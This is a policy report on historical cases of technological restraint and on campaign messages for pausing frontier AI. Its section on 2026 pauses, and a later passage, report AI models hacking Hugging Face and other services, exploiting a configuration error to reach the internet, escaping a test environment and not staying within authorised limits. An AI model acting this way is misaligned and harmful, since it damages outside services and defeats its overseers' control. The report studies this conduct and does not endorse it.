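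The failure matters for AI because conditions seemed so favourable. Only one country had the weapon, and people had seen what it did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki less than a year before. But the weapon had enormous military value, nothing could replace it, and each side would have had to take a serious risk before the other did. Historians still disagree about whether Washington expected Moscow to accept.

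Narrower agreements did better. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Parents had been alarmed that radioactive fallout was getting into milk and children's teeth, and other countries could easily detect atmospheric tests. But the three powers kept testing underground, and France and China, which had not joined, kept testing in the atmosphere for years. Well over half of all nuclear tests took place after the treaty.

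A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear tests, but it has never come into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons in the 25 years after it opened for signature.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* says test bans probably helped stop nuclear weapons from becoming ever more powerful, and notes that the largest nuclear explosion took place in 1961. The bans were only part of the reason, because missiles were also becoming more accurate, which gave armed forces less use for very large bombs.

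The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the more encouraging precedent. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. By Maas's count, governments have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, and South Africa dismantled bombs it had already built.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons, however, and did not ban them for everyone. The five countries that had tested them before the treaty kept them, and many others could go without because a nuclear-armed ally had promised to defend them. North Korea joined the treaty, left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. An AI agreement modelled on the treaty would let the United States and China keep building more powerful systems while they stopped everyone else,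 which is not what supporters of a pause are asking for.

### Weapons bans that few armies missed

President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. His advisers doubted that the weapons were of much use to a country with nuclear bombs. The convention prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it did not set up a body to check compliance.

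The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian network called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the programme existed but learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

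The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, then violated it on a huge scale for nearly two decades, which gives pessimists about treaties a very good case. The convention did help make biological weapons shameful, and AI Impacts notes that no country openly has a programme today. But shame mostly affects what governments do in public, so it would not be enough to stop a secret project that could produce a decisive advantage, as some people expect superintelligence to do.

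Governments agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the ban took effect in 1998. Unusually, they acted before the weapons were widely used. A Chinese company had already offered one for sale, and the American armed forces were developing another, which they cancelled. Little evidence has emerged since then of anyone blinding soldiers on purpose.

So governments don't always need a disaster before they act. They gave up little, though, because soldiers had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy. The ban also still let armies use lasers to aim and to dazzle people temporarily.

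### Refrigerants, fast airliners and edited babies

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest example of governments successfully restricting a profitable technology. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. After British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments took about two years to agree to cut production, and they later agreed to end it. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol, and use of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent.

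Cheating did occur. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one CFC, and others traced them largely to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the discovery. Anybody can sample the air, so inspectors didn't need to know in advance which factory to visit.

Bostrom's conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular technologies, so the protocol's success is not a counterexample. People still have refrigerators, and companies could accept the ban because they had substitutes to sell. A ban on superintelligence would have to deny people the capability itself.

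Supersonic airliners show how hard it is to tell restraint from commercial failure. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, and two years later regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The British and French Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but airlines flew only 14 of them. The ban removed many of the best routes, but Concorde burned so much fuel that it might have failed anyway. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban, so even a restriction that lasts half a century can end up only delaying a technology.

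No comprehensive global treaty governs human cloning, but many countries have prohibited reproductive cloning since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, and nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. Most researchers have also refrained from creating babies with heritable gene edits. Grace finds this notable because countries have held back without coordinating, even though genetic changes might make them more competitive.

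In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. In 2019 a court in China, a country that Americans often expect to ignore limits on such research, sentenced him to three years in prison, and no wave of imitators followed. But he had already edited the girls' genes, with a small team and without the knowledge of most of his colleagues.

Human reproductive cloning is the best candidate here for a technology abandoned for good. But thirty years is a short time, and the restraint has not yet been tested much, because few people badly want a clone. Couples who want children have fertility treatment, and the many failures in animal cloning would frighten most parents.

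### How does frontier AI compare?

The table compares frontier AI with the historical cases. The entries are rough judgements, and the value column shows how much the technology was worth to the people who would have had to give it up.

| Case | Who had to hold back | Military or commercial value | Ease of checking | Substitutes | Visible harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Two main rivals | Very high | Hard in a closed country | None | Two destroyed cities | Failed |
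| Nuclear tests in the open, 1963 | Three powers, with two outside | Moderate | Easy | Underground tests | Fallout in food | Limitation |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1968 | Dozens of countries | Very high | Moderate, with inspectors | Protection by allies | Two destroyed cities | Limitation, with some failures |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Dozens of countries | Doubtful | Very hard | Nuclear and ordinary weapons | Little in public view | Open programmes ended, large secret breach |
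| CFCs, 1987 | A limited number of producers | High | Fairly easy | Good | Ozone hole | Near-total abandonment |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | A few armies at first | Low | Moderate | Many other weapons | Very little | Abandonment so far |
| Supersonic airliners, 1971–73 | A few manufacturers | Doubtful | Very easy | Slower airliners | Noise | Delay and limitation |
| Cloned and gene-edited babies, since the 1990s | Many laboratories | Low so far | Hard | Fertility treatment | Little in humans | Delay so far, with one known breach |
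| Frontier AI | A few companies, mainly in two countries | Very high | Moderate for large training runs, hard for algorithms | Partial: narrower AI | Hacking, but no mass casualties | Brief pauses by companies |

No single column explains the outcomes. The Baruch Plan failed despite the destruction of Hiroshima, while the laser ban succeeded with hardly any victims. The difficulty of checking compliance left room for the Soviet biological weapons programme but has not led to widespread human cloning. Nine cases are also far too few to separate the effects of five factors, especially since the easiest cases tended to have several factors in their favour.

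Still, in its value and lack of a full substitute, frontier AI most resembles nuclear weapons, the technology that governments found hardest to give up. Companies could offer narrower AI for medicine or engineering instead of superintelligence, much as chemical companies offered new refrigerants. Nobody knows how much of superintelligence's benefit narrower AI could provide, and it would be a poor replacement for anyone seeking military superiority.

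The number of actors is more encouraging. AI Impacts points out that because so few companies make advanced chips, only a small group would have to cooperate for regulation to work. Inspectors could then monitor chips the way nuclear inspectors monitor enriched uranium and plutonium. The comparison isn't perfect because, unlike enriched uranium, data centres have many other uses.

AI also differs from these technologies in how much failure the world could tolerate. He Jiankui's breach affected three children, counting a later birth, and nine nuclear powers are less dangerous than twenty-five. AI Impacts argues that if one uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a global catastrophe, achieving for AI what regulators achieved for nuclear power would not be enough. This is a strong reason not to be reassured by partial successes, but it applies less to ordinary AI harms such as fraud, where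 every case regulators prevent is a gain.

Countries found it easier to give up a technology on their own if it required years of work with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, if a single institution controlled it, or if the public disliked it. Maas thought in 2022 that these features were absent or weaker for AI. He was clearly right about the first two, since companies earn money from every new model and several of them compete. Public opinion has since shifted, and most Americans now tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast.

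### Have advocates picked the favourable cases?

A list of successes can't show how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching earlier work for promising examples of restraint. This is a reasonable way to learn how restraint can happen, but it would be a poor basis for estimating the odds of restraining AI because it leaves out the technologies that went ahead unrestrained.

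Maas has assembled about 160 candidate cases of technologies being held back, and says that many need much more investigation. Even if all of them proved genuine, they would not show how often restraint succeeds without a count of the technologies that people seriously considered holding back. The success rate would be 80 per cent if that count were 200, and 1 per cent if it were 16,000.

Failed attempts at restraint are easy to find. In 1899 European powers promised not to use shells that spread poison gas, but in 1915 Germany released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, which the wording didn't cover. In 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of American scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to continue within months. His decision may be the closest parallel to the claim that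 AI is a race with China, because fear of a rival outweighed the advice of the people who knew most about the weapon.

Some of the supposed successes also look weaker on closer inspection. Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, but Japanese villagers kept many guns for hunting and driving animals from their crops. The policy is better described as strict control in a country that was mostly at peace.

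Maas argues that there is also a bias in the other direction, because people remember the weapons that governments built and forget the ones they turned down. Few people have heard of Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, or of the radioactive "death dust" that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up. Governments abandoned some such projects because they feared the risks, had treaty obligations or faced public pressure. Others could never have worked, so the government gave up nothing of value, and people who learn of an abandoned project may easily assume that it was one of these.

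Nobody knows which bias is larger. A fairer study would start with a fixed group, such as every weapon the American and Soviet armed forces formally proposed between 1945 and 1990, and find out what happened to each. Maas doesn't claim to have answered the question for AI. In a forum version of his essay, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, he writes that he expects restraint "should be explored amongst other avenues".

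### How long does restraint last?

According to AI Impacts, most of the evidence for worldwide pauses covers about 50 years. Its main example is nuclear power in the United States. It says someone in 1978 would have been astonished to learn that no new plant would be built until 2023, though it acknowledges in a footnote that these dates aren't quite fair, since a reactor started in 1973 opened in 2016. Even so, heavy regulation stifled a major industry for decades without a police state, and the rest of the economy didn't collapse.

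A ban may delay a technology for a long time without stopping it permanently, partly because even a small yearly risk of failure accumulates. If a ban had a 2 per cent chance of failing each year (an invented figure), it would have about a 36 per cent chance of surviving 50 years and a 13 per cent chance of surviving 100. If better enforcement halved the yearly risk to 1 per cent, those chances would rise to 61 and 37 per cent.

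As long as the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, the ban will almost certainly fail eventually, as Bostrom's conjecture implies. But halving the risk doubles the average wait from 50 years to 100. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI often overlook this and treat temporary delays as no delay at all.

For AI, the yearly risk might well rise as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. AI Impacts expects that a long pause would also slow progress in algorithms, because money and talented people would move to other industries. The history of nuclear power gives this some support. When countries stopped building many reactors, engineers lost the chance to learn how to build them cheaply, and reactors stayed expensive.

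The history of geoengineering research suggests that even an unwritten rule that has held for thirty years can weaken very quickly once a respected person stops following it. AI Impacts says that the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on this research in 2006, and that two years later the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that governments could keep up a strict halt for several decades. He points to the number of actors able to build dangerous AI, changes of political leadership and the difficulty of checking research on algorithms. But he thinks a limited or temporary slowdown could make a significant difference.

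He weighs the harm of delay against its benefit. Roughly 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers at once, he calculates that waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether one cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival (the lower figure) or about people alive now (the higher figure).

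Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily meet that standard for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades. He also reports that Bostrom, in a 2026 analysis that counts only the interests of people alive today, favours a delay of at most a few years. Both therefore think a short, well-used pause can be worth having, and someone campaigning for one does not need to prove that humanity can give up superintelligence for ever.

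### The pauses of 2026

The most recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which said on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face and four other services in July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, but only for the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while smaller ones went ahead. "We temporarily slowed the pace of scaling," the company said in a statement quoted in Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It later said it had restarted the large run on 28 August.

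OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company moved resources towards safety. On the day of the announcement, however, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters of "an incredible feeling of urgency to advance", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). He also spoke of preparing for similar advances outside OpenAI, which suggests that the company expects its rivals to keep going.

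OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing training of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The company said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

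Anthropic took narrower steps, announcing on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. In late September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up, or at least postponed, the income from a finished product, but a company can still use an unreleased model to develop the next one.

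These decisions refute the claim that competition leaves developers no choice at all. Two leading companies stopped valuable work while their rivals were free to continue. But the companies gave up little time. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, about an eighth of America's estimated seven-month lead over China. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", when a developer slows down without falling behind, from "dropping out of the race", when it stops even though others will overtake it, and nothing that happened in 2026 comes close to the latter.

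The pauses would also have trouble passing AI Impacts' test for resisting temptation, which requires concern about harm to others. A company whose models hack other businesses faces lawsuits, investigations and angry customers. OpenAI therefore had strong selfish reasons to fix its security before continuing, but those reasons might be much weaker for a danger that had not yet embarrassed it.

Outsiders also could not fully check what OpenAI did. In a review earlier in 2026, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the repairs. OpenAI also resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. A rival that had stopped training in September and relied on such announcements could have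 stayed paused for three weeks longer than OpenAI did.

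## Which replies have been tried, and do they work?

Campaigners have answered the claims that AI is inevitable or a race with China in five main ways. They point to past restraint, propose that rivals stop together, stress that people decide what to build, show that most people want caution, or expose what those making the claims stand to gain. No known experiment has tested whether any of these replies makes people more confident that limits on AI would work. The nearest evidence comes from climate research, a study of chatbot persuasion, and the FrameWorks Institute's research on how to talk about AI.

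| Reply | Belief it is meant to restore | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| "We have done this before" | Governments can adopt limits and keep to them | AI may be harder to limit than earlier technologies |
| "Both sides together" | Rivals would hold back too | They may cheat or refuse to sign |
| "People build this and can decide" | Nothing forces anybody to build it | People in other countries may decide differently |
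| "Most people want this" | Enough people agree to make acting together worthwhile | Governments may ignore them |
| "Look who is saying it" | The claim deserves less trust | The claim may still be true |

### "Both sides together"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to back international work on the technical tools and rules for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories accept much of the race narrative. They write that competition strongly discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and conclude that the world needs a way to slow everybody down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem the same way.

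The conclusion follows, since a country that would be foolish to stop alone can still gain from a joint agreement. But the argument could backfire, because a reader who remembers only the premise will have heard more than 1,200 insiders confirm that it would be foolish for anyone to stop.

The letter's modest request helped it attract signatures. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that people who thought it was too early to start a slowdown could still sign if they wanted to prepare for one. He quotes a count in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's, including DeepMind. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

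The signatories agree on less than a reader might assume from how many signed. In The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google calls deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he thought a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would prefer that companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

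Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter understates the danger. He objected especially to the promise that extra time would let society "develop security measures, and strengthen oversight", because he thinks neither could restrain a superintelligence that improves itself. He thinks the wording leaves readers feeling that ordinary methods can solve the problem. If he is right, the letter restores hope partly by making the danger look smaller than it is.

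It is hard to tell what the letter achieved. Amodei, who signed it, called for slower development less than seven weeks later, and the US and China announced their dialogue on AI that September. Both might have happened anyway, and no published poll compares the beliefs of people who read the letter with those of people who didn't.

In one comment that thezvi quotes, a man called Nick does describe changing his mind. He used to think slowing down was pointless, like slightly delaying a roller coaster. Then he saw how much AI agents had sped up the best safety researchers he knew, and he concluded that another six months might now affect how things turn out decisively. He was persuaded by what researchers could do with the time. None of the five replies explains this, although people have little reason to want a pause unless they think it would make AI safer.

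Treaty proposals go further than the letter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted for MIRI, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The plan has three main parts.

- *Limits on training.* Nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and training runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the upper limit.
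- *Control of chips.* Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.
- *Limits on research.* Governments would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to check. They would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban.

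This is a serious answer to the objection that China would cheat. Scher and colleagues also want more than an American pause, because they think a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Even an agreement between the two countries would probably gain only a couple of years unless they enforced it worldwide.

But they say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that it would give up America's lead, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. A strict treaty can therefore make it easier to believe that rivals will comply but harder to believe that the treaty will be adopted. In the invented example at the start of this report, a 50 per cent chance of adoption, a 40 per cent chance that rivals follow and a 60 per cent cut in risk gave an expected cut of 12 per cent. If inspections raise the chance that rivals follow from 40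 to 70 per cent, but the harsh terms lower the chance of adoption from 50 to 20 per cent, the expected cut falls to 8.4 per cent.

Campaigners also can't promise that the inspections would work. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic argue for the option of a temporary slowdown, but they expect verification to be harder than in traditional arms control, according to DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* (2026).

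Some evidence suggests the public would be open to these replies. Most of the conservative men in Engagious' focus groups supported a binding international agreement, and people in the climate experiments wanted their own country to do more when others cut emissions. But most Americans don't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI, and nobody has yet tested whether describing inspections to them would change their minds.

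### "We have done this before"

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched around the UN General Assembly in September 2025, relies heavily on precedent. Its signatories, who include former heads of state and Nobel laureates, urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer may cross. The organisers suggest, for example, banning AI systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission.

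The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign says on its website that such limits are possible. It cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the bans on landmines and ozone-depleting chemicals, and several other agreements. The organisers write that when inaction would be too catastrophic, "humanity has consistently come together" to make binding rules.

"Consistently" is wrong, as the failure of the Baruch Plan shows. The organisers also cite the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that hostile countries can cooperate, without mentioning that the Soviet Union secretly violated it for nearly two decades. Opponents will point this out, and a reader who learns of the violation from them may distrust the better examples.

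One better example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. That figure covers only declared weapons, and international investigators concluded that Syria used chemical weapons after joining. The landmine treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons are worse models for AI, because the largest military powers refused to join them and a treaty on superintelligence would achieve little without the United States and China. The organisers praise both for succeeding despite those refusals.

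The ozone agreement is probably the most attractive precedent to cite in a short message. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* notes that governments negotiated it quickly even though the chemicals mattered to American industries worth more than $350 billion in today's money. But *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists other conditions that made agreement easier, besides good substitutes. People could readily understand the threat of skin cancer, and scientists agreed on the cause and the remedy. For some influential countries, the benefits justified acting alone.

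That last condition makes the analogy a weak answer to the race narrative, because people who fear a race with China believe that acting alone would leave America worse off. The Montreal Protocol is evidence that governments sometimes agree quickly, but not that they agree when each would gain by breaking its word.

Opponents can also cite precedents. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* quotes researchers who called the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, "largely ineffective" and thought its history supported pessimism. If campaigners ask people to judge an AI treaty's prospects by past treaties, some will think of Kyoto.

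Events in AI itself may be more persuasive. Fortune reports that in 2026 Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model after officials judged its capabilities. These cases are direct evidence that a government can hold back a leading AI company during a supposed race. They don't prove that Washington could stop companies from training new models, because they concern access to finished ones.

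The nearest randomised test of a precedent message is about climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* describes a tournament of 11 short exercises, one of which showed people examples of collective action that had influenced climate policies. The researchers included it because earlier work suggested that such examples could increase hope and the belief that people can achieve change together. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* reports 59,508 eligible participants in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. The researchers chose exercises that people could finish within five minutes and compared each with a group that did none, according to *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*.

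Effects across the tournament were small. The largest average gain in support for climate policy was 2.6 per cent, from a different exercise in which people wrote a letter to a member of a future generation. No exercise led people to do more of a tedious task that earned real tree planting. Success stories therefore seem unlikely to change opinion much after one reading, though they may help people who hear them often. The stories also showed that citizens can influence policy, and that is easier to believe than the claim that China would keep to a treaty.

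No known experiment has randomly assigned people to read about a past success, such as ozone recovery or an arms treaty, as a reason to think governments can limit AI.

### "People build this and can decide"

Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, responds to the inevitability narrative by pointing to the choices it hides. In *AI's dominance is not inevitable, according to a tech ethicist*, published in Fast Company Middle East, he argues that businesses, universities and hospitals should each adopt AI gradually and only where it proves useful. He also cites American schools that banned smartphones after years in which people treated the phones as a fact of life.

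Eisikovits's answer works well for everyday uses of AI. A school, for example, can ban phones whatever neighboring schools do. The answer works less well for superintelligence, and he himself says that the argument about keeping up with China and Russia "has real purchase" in national security, although he worries that it crowds out arms control.

Developers can feel trapped by one another's choices. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has indicated he is building advanced AI partly because he believes it would happen without him. If several developers reason this way, each one's belief helps make the others' beliefs true. Telling one developer that they are free to stop doesn't solve the problem, because they already know that.

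The FrameWorks Institute, a think tank that studies how to communicate about social issues, has done the most research on this reply. It reports using four methods to test messages on 8,255 Americans from December 2022 to August 2024.

| Method | Participants | What researchers measured | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one interviews, in December 2022 and August 2024 | 100 | How people talked about AI before and after reading a message | Qualitative |
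| Pilot survey | 250 | Agreement with nine statements about AI, before and after reading one of five definitions | Quantitative, but everyone read a definition |
| Focus groups, in August 2023 | 36 | How people used the messages in discussion | Qualitative |
| Three survey experiments | 7,867 | Views on bias in AI, policies, collective efficacy, the issue's importance and misconceptions about AI | Quantitative, with random assignment and a group that read nothing |

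The numbers in the table add up to 8,253, two short of the stated total. The dates also conflict. According to the published methods, the survey experiments ran between July 2022 and March 2023, partly before the testing supposedly began. These discrepancies don't undermine the findings, but they are a reason to want the full data.

FrameWorks bases its advice on the definitions. It recommends describing AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that AI isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In the pilot survey, people understood AI better after reading any of the five definitions, and 21 per cent said their understanding had changed. Since everybody read a definition, some of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice.

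In the focus groups, people who read the basic definition began to talk about AI as something that needs human involvement. FrameWorks Institute says this "seemed to give participants a sense" that humans could decide how best to use AI. Adding that AI isn't conscious had a stronger effect in the focus groups and interviews, where people moved from describing AI as an outside force taking over society to calling it a technology humans can control. This result is the most relevant to the inevitability narrative, but it rests on researchers' reading of conversations with at most 136 people.

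The survey experiments give firmer but narrower results. Two messages explained that people choose the data, design the systems and interpret the results. They reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4 and 6 per cent relative to the group that read nothing, but only one of these effects was statistically significant. Other messages increased awareness of bias. One of them, which compared AI to an echo of a society in which a few people hold most of the power, led to 6.5 per cent more agreement that biased generative AI causes harm.

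Even these results could be due to chance. The researchers tested 32 messages over the three experiments, with five groups of questions each time, which makes 160 possible comparisons. About eight would have passed the 5 per cent significance threshold by chance even if no message had any effect. FrameWorks Institute charts only the few results that support its recommendations.

The survey experiments also measured collective efficacy, which is very close to the belief that people can govern AI's risks. People rated how far they agreed with statements such as "it is realistic to believe that our government can reduce bias in AI", and answered similar questions about companies and society as a whole. Several messages seem designed to raise this belief, including two that began by saying we can create a better future together. But FrameWorks reports no effect of any message on collective efficacy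 or on support for policies.

The report may have left out some successes, but that would be odd because it was meant to support its advice. More likely the messages had little effect, or one too small to detect. If the researchers divided people equally, each message had about 225 readers. With groups of that size, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more. The war-risk article in GovAI's experiment on China shifted opinion by about 0.15 standard deviations, and an effect of that size could easily be missed.

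The FrameWorks Institute's later advice goes further than these results justify. *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tells campaigners that separating AI from human intelligence "reduces fatalism and fear" and that talking about power increases support for regulation. The interviews offer some evidence for the claim about power, since people who read about powerful interests suggested remedies such as tighter regulation of the industry. But suggesting a remedy in an interview doesn't show that someone has become more likely to support it, and the published experimental results show no such increase.

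### Can people who warn of catastrophe use these messages?

FrameWorks wanted people to think about discrimination and other present harms, and it considers it progress when they stop worrying about an AI takeover. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. Learning that AI isn't conscious seemed to reassure them that humans were in control.

Someone who believes superintelligence could kill everyone can't honestly offer that reassurance. An AI can be dangerous whether or not it is conscious, like the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Calling AI a pattern-finding process also tells people little about systems that can plan and act on their own, and FrameWorks concedes that its definition leaves out technical detail.

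A message that raises people's sense of control by making the danger seem smaller could also leave them calm and uninterested in a pause. This is only a concern, because FrameWorks Institute did not report whether its participants became more or less willing to limit advanced AI.

Campaigners can still use part of the message. People control whether to train a more powerful system, but they might not control the system afterwards. Campaigners can say both, and give the possible loss of control as the reason to act before training. FrameWorks didn't test that combination.

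The emphasis on human involvement may also become less accurate over time. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies succeed, fewer people will make the decisions that FrameWorks describes, though executives will still decide whether to start the work and governments will still be able to forbid it.

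### "Most people want this"

The 2025 statement on superintelligence is the best-known attempt to counter resignation with public opinion. The Future of Life Institute released it on 22 October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, quotes the organisers as saying they wanted "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush. Common knowledge means that people hold a belief and also know that others hold it.

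That is a sensible aim, because many people underestimate how widely others share their views. Correcting such mistakes increased support for action on climate change. The choice of signatories also helps. A conservative might dismiss a letter from Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, but would find it harder to dismiss one that Steve Bannon also signed.

The institute published a poll alongside the statement. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 73 per cent supported robust regulation and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, turned the 5 per cent figure into the claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".

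The 95 per cent claim overstates the poll, because it counts everyone who didn't choose the status quo, including people who were unsure. A clear majority, 64 per cent, wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI yet, and that figure would have been much easier to defend.

Signatories also describe the proposal differently. The text calls for a "prohibition", but the computer scientist Stuart Russell says in the same press release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only requires adequate safety measures. Vague wording helps a statement gather support but lets opponents question what the majority has agreed to.

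Publicising a majority view can also backfire if no action follows. In the same poll, most people expected someone to develop superhuman AI anyway. Somebody who hears both results could conclude that public opinion makes no difference. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, comes close to suggesting this when he complains that nobody developing these systems has asked humanity whether doing so is acceptable. A message about shared opinion therefore needs to explain how voters can turn that opinion into policy.

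### "Look who is saying it"

In the same press release, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt attacked companies' motives, saying that they want AI that will "make zillions of dollars serving ads" and that this is what they mean by building superintelligence. Eisikovits is more careful, noting that AI companies have an obvious interest in people seeing the technology as inevitable and that listeners should ask who is making the claim and why.

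This reply may make listeners warier of executives, but it gives them no reason to think a law would work. It may even make them feel more powerless, if they conclude that rich companies control everything.

Opponents can also use it against any campaign. Many signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" work for companies that might gain from rules that hold back their competitors, and Trump's former adviser David Sacks has accused Amodei of wanting such rules.

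*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that brief warnings help. Researchers randomly chose some people to read a general warning before they talked with an AI model that tried to change their views. In the second study, another group read the same warning and information about the model's specific motives. The researchers measured people's opinions before and after the conversations, which lasted at least three exchanges.

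However, most people have little idea what a chatbot has been told to argue, so a warning can give them new information. Voters already know that politicians want votes and that Nvidia sells chips, and reminding them may change little.

### Answering a claim without spreading it

Every rebuttal has to mention the claim, at least indirectly, and people tend to believe a statement more when they have heard it before. A headline such as "AI is not inevitable" repeats the words "AI" and "inevitable" to people who may read no further. The FrameWorks Institute advises campaigners to begin by explaining in plain terms how AI works, rather than with stories in which AI is an unstoppable force.

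Campaigners have little reason to worry that rebutting a claim will strengthen belief in it. The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and no correction made people believe the false claim more on average. A clear rebuttal will usually do more good than leaving a popular claim unanswered.

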